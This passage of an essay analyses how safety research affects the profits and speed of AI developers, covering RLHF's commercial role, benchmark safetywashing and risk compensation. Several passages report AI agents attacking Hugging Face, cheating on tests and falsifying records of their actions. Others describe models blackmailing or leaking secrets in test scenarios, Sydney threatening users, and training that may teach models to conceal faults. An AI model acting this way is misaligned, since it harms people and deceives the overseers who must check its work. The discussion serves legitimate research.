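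Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, proposes a broader class of substitutes called Tool AI. Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the combination much more dangerous than any one of the three. Tool AI would leave out at least one of them or keep it under strict control. Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI and "would still be an enormous industry". Physicists, in Aguirre's view, need better tools more than an artificial colleague. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer without AGI.

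If such systems took enough business to cut V from 1000 to 700, the AGI project would return minus 5.5%. Investors in AI as a whole might lose nothing, because a company that could build the substitute for 70 instead of 100, with the other terms unchanged, would earn the 35% originally expected from AGI. Substitutes would mainly hurt companies that had already invested in AGI and could not easily switch.

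Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that buyers will choose agents anyway, partly for economic reasons. Buyers want a task done, and advice is only a means to that. Having a person carry out the AI's advice also limits how much the AI can speed up the work. If human checking takes half the time in a trading firm, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the firm's speed. Human involvement can also make results worse. Branwen reports that by around 2007, chess teams combining people and computers were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes.

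Branwen's second reason is that agents should also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that cannot. An agent can choose not to act when acting is useless, so with enough training it should at least match any tool.

Some evidence supports the economic argument. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) reports on a study he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson of 51 successful business deployments of AI. The median productivity gain was 71% where agents worked alone and referred difficult cases to people, compared with 30% where people had to approve the AI's work. Companies may give agents more freedom when the work is easy to automate, so the freedom may not account for the whole difference. But a gap that large would give buyers a strong reason to prefer agents.

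Bengio does not dispute the demand for agents. Fortune (2026) reports that he said at Davos in 2025 that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck". He has since extended his design and told Wiblin that an honest predictor could become a capable agent with similar safety guarantees. Someone would ask the predictor how likely an action was to achieve the user's goal safely, then act on the answer. A careless person could leave out the safety condition, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such a person could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent. If converting the tool is that easy, a rival can sell the agent version, and the safer product may keep its customers only where the law restricts agents.

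The same research could also raise the return on AGI. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. The guardrail would estimate the harm an agent's next action might cause and block the action if the risk was too high. If it cost a developer 5 and raised permitted uses from 0.5 to 0.6, the return would rise from 35% to about 54%. LawZero has raised about $35 million, and a full-scale rival to the leading models would cost billions, so for now it is much better placed to help AGI developers than to take their customers.

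Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because if it were, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their present methods. Wiblin suggested that a company far behind the leaders might take the risk because it has less to lose, and Bengio found this plausible. Such a company could profit from a substitute for the leaders' models, even if it lowered the leaders' return.

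### Rules that a developer cannot evade

Better methods of checking can cost developers money, because they let a government enforce its limits on AGI.

Aguirre describes how computer chips could provide such checks. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to prove its location, how much work it had done and which training program it had run. A chip could also stop working until a regulator renewed its licence. Aguirre wants to use these features to cap the computing behind any AI model's output at 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used when Aguirre wrote. The cap would have very little effect on the return if nobody could enforce it. If it kept a developer from finishing an AGI, the developer would lose most of the value it hoped to sell.

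Aguirre also wants strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm whether or not it had been careless. Under ordinary rules, a victim usually has to prove carelessness, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the company's system works. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and would give a "safe harbour" to developers who can show that a system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Such a law would make agents more expensive relative to tools, which could partly offset the commercial advantage that Branwen describes.

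The effect on the return depends on how much the developer can pay. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost other people 5000. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, full liability adds an expected cost of 500, far more than the project could earn. The developer would build only if h fell below about 1%. Society would gain at any h below about 7%. Full liability would therefore also stop some worthwhile projects, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only 30% of the value.

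However, a company with assets of 200 cannot pay 5000, so its expected cost is only 20 and its return falls from 35% to 15%. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to large companies, and therefore wants executives to be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. Judges could also order dangerous work to stop. Tan's proposal that developers deposit money before deployment addresses the same weakness. Courts may soon clarify how far existing law applies, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

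Once liability is in force, later safety progress is worth more to the developer. For the company with assets of 200, halving the chance of catastrophe raises the return from 15% to 32.5%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points without liability. Methods that make liability enforceable can therefore lower the return on AGI while giving companies a stronger reason to pay for other safety research.

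Rules may also bring in customers. In the table, required safety spending of 60 turns a profit into a small loss. If the same rules reassured the public enough to raise permitted uses from 0.5 to 0.7, the return would go back to 35%. Aschenbrenner's warning about clumsy regulation supports this reply, because a government with no reliable way to check a system might ban it.

### When a standard helps the companies that must meet it

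Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a safety standard can help or hurt developers, depending partly on who has to meet it. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds. Their joint revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product.

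The table applies their model to a case in which the two companies share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety standard | Safety of the final product | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 in any case, so it stops spending on safety and leaves that to the specialist. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without a standard. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak standard for specialists has this effect. A developer of general-purpose AI might therefore welcome rules that apply only to its customers.

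In the third row, both companies earn more and the product is twice as safe. They could not reach this result through an unenforced promise. Once the general developer had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, leaving the general developer a profit of only 0.125. The general developer would foresee this and spend less at the start. The law lets each company rely on the other, which gives companies another reason to want regulation.

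Even so, the return on each unit of money falls. In the third row, the general developer earns a third more profit but spends four times as much, so its profit drops from 300% of its spending to 100%. A developer with plenty of money would gladly accept the standard, but one that could raise only a limited amount might prefer to put it into several projects with higher returns.

Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which the companies can improve performance as well as safety. If work on one makes the other cheaper, a safety standard that covers both companies leads them to invest in performance and exceed the required level of safety. If work on one makes the other more expensive, the standard reduces their incentive to improve performance. In a simulation with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding standards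 for the general developer raised safety without reducing performance.

These gains depend on customers paying more for a safer product, which is plausible for a medical AI that makes fewer mistakes. But extra spending on protection against a catastrophe that customers do not think about might bring in no revenue. In that case, the loss in the earlier example would be a better guide to the return.

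### Methods that every rival gets

A safety method can save a developer money without raising its profit. Suppose two companies offer equally good AI agents that do a task for $10, of which $3 pays for checking the work. Researchers then publish a method that cuts that cost to $1. If one company keeps charging $10, the other can take its customers by charging $9. Competition may continue until both charge $8, which would give customers the whole saving. Each company would have gained more if it alone had the method.

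The return formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a free method halves the chance of catastrophe and raises permitted uses from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected value of AGI to everyone then rises from 450 to 570. If a developer still captured 30% of that value, its return would rise from 35% to 71%. But if competition cut its share to about 24%, its return would stay at 35% and the entire increase would go to other people.

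A developer that already had a safer product could do worse than this. If customers had been paying extra for its reputation, and the published method made every rival's product as safe, its share might fall to 20%. Its return would then be 14%, even though AGI had become safer and more useful. Such a developer would have a reason to keep its best safety methods secret, as Aschenbrenner feared.

Competition does not always pass the whole gain on to customers. Customers may find it expensive to change supplier, or a shortage of computing power may stop rivals from taking on more business. The gain is also likely to last longer if using the method takes skill that rivals lack.

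### How much of AGI's value a developer can keep

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and investor who studies the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks developers greatly overestimate how much of AI's value they will capture. He says many of them, and their investors, expect the first company to reach AGI to take in close to the world's total white-collar wages, which he puts at about $30 trillion a year. In his view, most of that money will go to the businesses that use AI and then, through lower prices, to their customers.

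Graylin's main evidence is the price of competing models. In mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Graylin expects most customers to choose a cheap model that is good enough. At the end of May, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, were open Chinese models.

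He also points to Cisco, which sold much of the equipment behind the early internet. The internet grew as investors had hoped and Cisco's sales kept rising, but its shares fell by more than 85% after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

Anthropic's revenue is the obvious objection to Graylin's argument. He reports that it reached an annual rate of $44 billion in May 2026, about 40 times its level at the start of 2025. He replies that much of this came from a rush to try agents, that customers have no loyalty, and that political decisions can take revenue away suddenly. He also notes that cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend heavily on computing from those same companies.

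His reply is a forecast, whereas the revenue has already been earned. Many customers paid Anthropic almost 30 times DeepSeek's price, so they evidently did not see the two as interchangeable. But revenue is not profit, and Graylin says the developers themselves forecast no real profits for another three or four years. Investors can overpay for a growing business, as they did with Cisco, but that does not establish whether they have done so here. Graylin also assumes that no developer will gain a lasting lead, which could prove wrong if an AGI helped its owner build better successors faster than rivals could copy them.

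At the other extreme, Bengio and colleagues cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in total. A developer that captured a thousandth of that would receive $10 trillion. If the value is that large, investors would still fund a project despite any of the safety results above. Suppose V in the invented case were 10,000 instead of 1000. Cutting permitted uses to 0.35 would lower the return from 1250% to 845%, and tripling the required safety spending would lower it to 864%.

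If Graylin is closer to the truth, modest safety costs could decide whether a project goes ahead. The next table uses V = 1000 again and shows the effect of raising safety spending from 20 to 30.

| Developer's share of the value (w) | Return with safety spending of 20 | Return with safety spending of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 23% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 23% | 3.5% | −6% |

A developer with a 30% share can cover the extra cost of 10 and still make a good profit. With a 23% share, the same requirement turns a small profit into a loss. Helpful safety results also matter more when returns are low. A developer with a 22% share would lose 1% of its money in the starting case, but halving the chance of catastrophe would raise its return to 4.5%, enough that investors who should have refused the project might fund it.

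## How much investment training on human feedback brought in

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of a safety method being used to make a commercial product. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed it, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. In early 2023, one of those researchers and one of his critics estimated how much investment ChatGPT had brought into AI and how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. Their estimates of how much sooner ranged from under a week to sixteen weeks.

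### How InstructGPT learned from people

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest promising way to align AI was to train a system to behave in ways people rate highly. He expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good work from bad, or if a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to doubted that even the basic method was affordable, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws. Christiano wanted to get it working so that people could start on those flaws.

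By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to make InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to score answers so that the ones people preferred came out higher.
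3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model turns its scores into a prediction about people:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A, and if the gap is two points, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. When researchers tested reward models on choices made by contractors whose data had not been used in training, the models predicted about 70% of them correctly. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

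A language model trained only to maximize the score might learn to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Step 3 therefore includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that step 1 produced.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

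The safety gains were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic when prompted for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues call its willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. RLHF had made the model more obedient, which is very valuable to customers but can harm other people.

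The final training stage also took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. (Leike's higher estimate also counted staff and payments to contractors.) In line with the short argument, Ouyang and colleagues concluded from their measurements that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

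OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

In his essay, published that same month, Christiano argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' income because simpler training methods did nearly as well. He also argued that once it did matter, companies would have adopted it without help from safety researchers. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by days rather than months.

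Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the essay appeared, commented that he was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

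When Christiano asked how this fit with total investment in AI, Habryka estimated the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. He thought the total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that to have brought in $10 billion. Habryka thought this share was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

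Another commenter thought the total was inflated. The commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, and thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. Habryka had justified his estimate as a share of the total, so a smaller total would lower his dollar figure but not his percentage. If the total were $100 billion, the same shares would attribute $2–5 billion to ChatGPT.

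Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of AI investment. He was probably happy to accept a figure of $10 billion in extra investment on a base of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in only one year. If progress were proportional to investment, one year of 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by about 1 to 2.5 weeks. The actual effect is probably smaller, because returns diminish and skilled people are scarce. Christiano estimated that the decision to release ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall.

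Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did, and counted each dollar as three to five dollars of typical AI investment. This multiplier alone would raise an estimate of one or two weeks to three to ten. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between the big companies much more than one would expect from the money. He had little confidence in the multiplier, and Christiano's figures were also guesses.

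These figures are all for ChatGPT, so RLHF's effect depends on its share of ChatGPT's success. Habryka put that share at half or more, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot without reinforcement learning and had almost the same success, in which case RLHF accounts for very little. The two therefore disagreed much more about RLHF's effect than about ChatGPT's.

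### Whether another method would have done as well

Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022. Text-davinci-002 learned only by imitating good answers, while its successor, text-davinci-003, was also trained with RLHF and came out a few days before ChatGPT. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly for reasons other than RLHF: OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, anybody could use it, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. The public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

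Habryka replied that RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control over what the chatbot would refuse to say. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that whenever a company released a chatbot, journalists tricked it into saying something racist, and the company withdrew it or promised to do better. OpenAI's main defence against this was RLHF. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were much weaker.

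The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support. People preferred the model trained with the full method about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only with the first step, imitating contractors' answers. But text-davinci-002 used a better form of imitation. A commenter who had read OpenAI's documentation explained that it learned from the model answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so the supposed alternative to RLHF also used human feedback. If the safety method is training on people's judgements in general, both models used it, and comparing them understates what it contributed.

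In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. It insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took it as a natural experiment in which the next-best method after RLHF had produced something no company could sell, and offered to bet that Microsoft could not fix it with more imitation training alone.

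Sydney was not a clean test of the effect of RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those had RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, and people were planting text online to steer it. Still, its failures are a reason to be wary of relying on the comparisons Christiano cited. Two models can do about equally well on ordinary questions but very differently when thousands of people are trying to embarrass their maker, and how a model behaves under that pressure may matter more to a company deciding whether to keep it on sale.

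### Whether someone else would have built it

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Christiano argued that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies with no ties to Christiano's circle. The only other company he could think of with an RLHF team was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

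Other developers' later use of RLHF confirms that the method is commercially valuable, but they had already seen it work, so their adoption is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to find it on their own.

A third commenter tried to use Christiano's defence against him, arguing that the safety researchers' work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have built it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, but that this can still matter a great deal. Getting RLHF earlier gave researchers more time to work on its flaws but also brought some investment forward, and one has to weigh the two. He added that safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF.

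### What the boom since 2023 adds

Investment has grown greatly since this exchange. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to Fortune, which makes $10 billion look small. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage for OpenAI.

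Habryka and Christiano would both have predicted a boom, so the boom can't show which of them was right. Habryka could say that ChatGPT started it, and Christiano could say that investment was bound to surge once people saw what the models could do. But when investment grows this fast, even a small change in timing can change the total by billions. Suppose investment is $300 billion a year and doubling annually. If ChatGPT brought that growth forward by just one month, investment that year would be about 6%, or $18 billion, higher. ChatGPT could therefore have added more than $10 billion to a year's investment even if Christiano was right that the boom would have come soon anyway.

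Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest all at once, when the technology was closer to being dangerous and a very powerful system cost less to train. On this view, some of the investment in 2023 replaced a more abrupt surge later. One reader replied that a delay would be worth more if people used it to decide not to rush at all.

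More investment also does not necessarily mean a higher return. ChatGPT clearly helped OpenAI, but if it also pushed Google into spending billions on a rival, it reduced the share of AGI's value that OpenAI could expect to keep. Habryka worried about the extra competitors at least as much as about the money. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a race with more competitors is more dangerous.

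### Which safety measures rise with capability

Nielsen uses ChatGPT as an example of alignment work in general, but RLHF may be unusual. It changed what every user saw, cost little, and could improve a model that OpenAI had already paid for. A method for detecting hidden goals does not give customers a noticeably better product.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable chat models also do better on safety tests. They gave each of 26 models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score captured about 71% of the differences between the models on those tests. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and safety, where 100% means that the two rankings are identical and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation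 of 67.5% with one another.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| People's choice between two models' answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Knowing how confident to be (RMS calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
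| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked capability. A developer can raise these scores just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Bigger models produced more flattery and contained more information that a terrorist could use.

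Human preference, which RLHF trains for, is in the upper half of the table. This is only indirect evidence for Habryka's view that RLHF was close to product development, because the study shows that more capable models tend to please people more, not that training a model to please people makes it more capable. Some models may also rank high on both capability and human preference because a rich company spent heavily on both.

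The lower half suggests that much safety research would have no such effect on capability, though it might still attract investment. Resistance to jailbreaks does not make a model more capable, but it can let a company release a model that it would otherwise have to withdraw. Habryka thought RLHF had done this for ChatGPT.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

Later studies make the safety scores look less trustworthy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. On one well-known bias test, the accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies often report that score as their only bias result for a new model, so a model that reasons better can appear less prejudiced.

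Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judged whether records of an agent's actions were safe. Models with more general knowledge scored much better when the measure counted both safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 71%), but hardly better when it counted only how often they recognised safe ones (16%). Ren and colleagues had also found that the correlation depends on the measure, with one measure of calibration at 20% and another at 96%. A company can therefore make its newest model look safer by choosing which measure to report.

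Wang and colleagues also placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs of the same pattern in several other tests. If this pattern holds, developers cannot rely on greater capability to solve the problems that matter most in an autonomous system. The evidence is still limited. Wang and colleagues first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests among seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

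A good score on a safety test may not mean less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety tests and finds that the field has neglected methods safety engineers developed over decades to estimate real risks.

### Is alignment just capability?

In 2026 the economics blogger Nicholas Decker made a much broader claim in *AI Alignment is the Default* than anyone had in the 2023 exchange. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a plan to pause AI development worldwide at a high level of capability and use the existing systems for alignment research. He sees no point in such a pause, because "alignment research is simply capabilities research". In his view, writing the code you asked for and refraining from killing people are both cases of a model doing what you want, and the same training teaches both. He compares alignment research to aviation safety. Engineers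 have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. They find a fault, fix it and look for the next one, and they could not have done this for aircraft that did not exist yet.

If Decker is right, the short argument holds in almost every case. Every improvement in alignment would also improve the product, and companies would pay for it.

One reader objected that training a model to behave well does not show whether it has adopted your goals or learned what you expect to see. The reader also pointed out that *AI 2040* proposes to study real, highly capable systems during the pause, so Decker's complaint about theorising in advance does not apply to the plan.

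Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing both. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him, each stronger than the demons, confident that beatings will keep working. Alexander asks whether this method would work on Decker, and if not, why it should work on an AI that can outthink its trainers.

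Alexander argues that AI agents, unlike aircraft, already try to hide their faults from inspectors. He cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They were trying to find out how a test would score them so that they could cheat, and some of them falsified records of their actions. By his account, they had already been through ordinary alignment training, including training in honesty. When developers reward success and punish only the cheating they catch, a model may learn not to get caught. He concedes that cheating learned this way does not always spread to other situations, and that companies will probably fix the specific fault behind this incident.

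Alexander's reply addresses Decker's plan to fix problems as they appear and does not directly answer the claim that alignment and capability research are the same. But the Hugging Face attack counts against that claim, because the agents were very good at their work and still did things their developers had forbidden. So do the results of Ren and colleagues, who found that some of what people call alignment improves as capability rises and some of it gets worse.

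RLHF mostly fixes faults that customers can see, which is why it brought in so much money. If Alexander is right about what such training teaches, a developer could keep attracting investment by removing visible faults while its models became better at concealing the rest.

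## Whether developers use safety gains to be more careful or to go faster

If a new safety method makes a system less dangerous, rather than only hiding its faults, the developer can keep its old speed and run less risk, or go faster until the risk returns to its earlier level. The racing laboratories in Gan's model do some of both. They speed up when safety work becomes more productive, but they still end up safer.

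There is little direct evidence of how AI companies make this choice. Economists have argued for fifty years about how drivers make it.

### What drivers did with seat belts

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. US rules of 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices in all new cars, and Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found signs that drivers had taken more risks since then. A driver who is less likely to be hurt in a crash has less reason to avoid one. Looking back in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before.

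Other researchers soon disagreed. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav tested the theory by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These people don't wear seat belts, so more belt use can affect them only by changing how other people drive. Using data from every US state from 1983 to 1997, they found that more belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Some earlier studies had found that belt use was correlated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav think this was because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and the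 correlation disappeared when they controlled for this.

They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The government's figure was 5,536, so the benefit was smaller than officials expected but still large. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says the remaining debate is about how strongly people respond in particular cases.

Unlike AI developers, drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts don't usually gain anything at other drivers' expense.

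### When competition uses up the gain

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* applies risk compensation to AI, using a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, each developer trades off safety against performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it have more of both. Competition pushes developers to use the gain to improve performance, which can leave their systems as risky as before.

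This stops once developers reach a "performance boundary", where making a system more capable is too expensive to be practical. Any further safety progress then reduces the risk.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A developer earns 1 for each unit of performance if nothing goes wrong, and loses 80 in a catastrophe. Each unit of performance raises the chance of catastrophe, and the developer can build a system with at most 40 units. The developer chooses the performance with the highest expected payoff.

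| Danger added by each unit | Performance the developer chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 20% | 16 |
| 0.25% | 40 | 10% | 28 |
| 0.125% | 40 | 5% | 34 |

The first halving of the danger doubles the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%, because the developer responds by building a much more powerful system. The second halving only brings the risk back to 10%. It takes a third halving to make everyone else safer than they were at the start, although the developer gains from each one.

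The example assumes the safety method works equally well at every level of performance, including levels the developer had thought too risky to build. Modeling Cooperation says that in its model, a breakthrough raises total risk only if this assumption holds and a particular rule determines who wins the competition. It considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. A method that works on today's models but fails on much stronger ones gives a developer less reason to build the stronger ones, provided the developer knows it fails.

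Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about rival countries. When they are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are already reckless, since they have little room to become more reckless.

### Why a reasonable developer might do both

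Going faster can be reasonable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which is under pressure to build but has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants more safety. It might have a competitor one year behind and think being overtaken would be disastrous, so it has to weigh the danger from its own AI against the danger from somebody else's.

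Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, argues that this developer would spend more on safety if it became more capable, because extra speed is worth less to a developer that is already progressing quickly. It would therefore be more willing to give some up.

Suppose the developer has a budget of 100 to divide between safety and speed. The risk from its own system is 5 divided by what it spends on safety, and the risk from a rival is 5 divided by what it spends on speed. The developer wants to minimize the sum of the two risks.

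| | Spent on safety | Spent on speed | Risk from its own AI | Risk from a rival's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Safety work twice as effective | 41 | 59 | 6% | 8.5% |
| Twice as much to spend | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5% |

When safety work becomes twice as effective, the developer moves some of its money into speed. The risk from its own AI ends up somewhat higher than the 5% it could have achieved by leaving its budget alone, but the total risk is lower. If the developer has twice as much money, it doubles its spending on safety.

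Redwood Research expects the effect of greater capability to be weaker in practice, because advances leak to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. The example also assumes that the rival really is dangerous. Any developer can say that it must hurry because its competitors are worse, and Tan's model showed what happens when two rivals both believe this.

Redwood Research also describes a developer that cares much less about catastrophe than the people trying to influence it. Safety-minded employees might threaten to quit unless the developer makes concessions, up to a limit on how much it must give up. If the employees choose the concessions, they will ask for those that reduce risk the most within that limit. A better safety method then reduces risk further, because the developer still gives up the same amount.

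This works less well when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. It may fund a useless method that reassures them and leave a very effective one unused because nobody outside the company is asking for it. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be more important than the simple ones, and it favours methods that outsiders can check.

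### Cheaper computing

A developer's rivals may also react when it becomes more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster costs every developer the prize and imposes a further loss. Performance and safety depend on computing as follows:

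performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Odds of 9 mean the developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. The term θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

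When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is below α/β, and less likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster buys four times as much computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 93%. If θ is 1.5, its chance falls to about 86%, because the added performance raises the risk by more than the added safety work lowers it.

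If researchers found safety methods that worked almost as well on powerful systems as on weak ones, θ would fall, and cheaper computing might begin to make AI safer.

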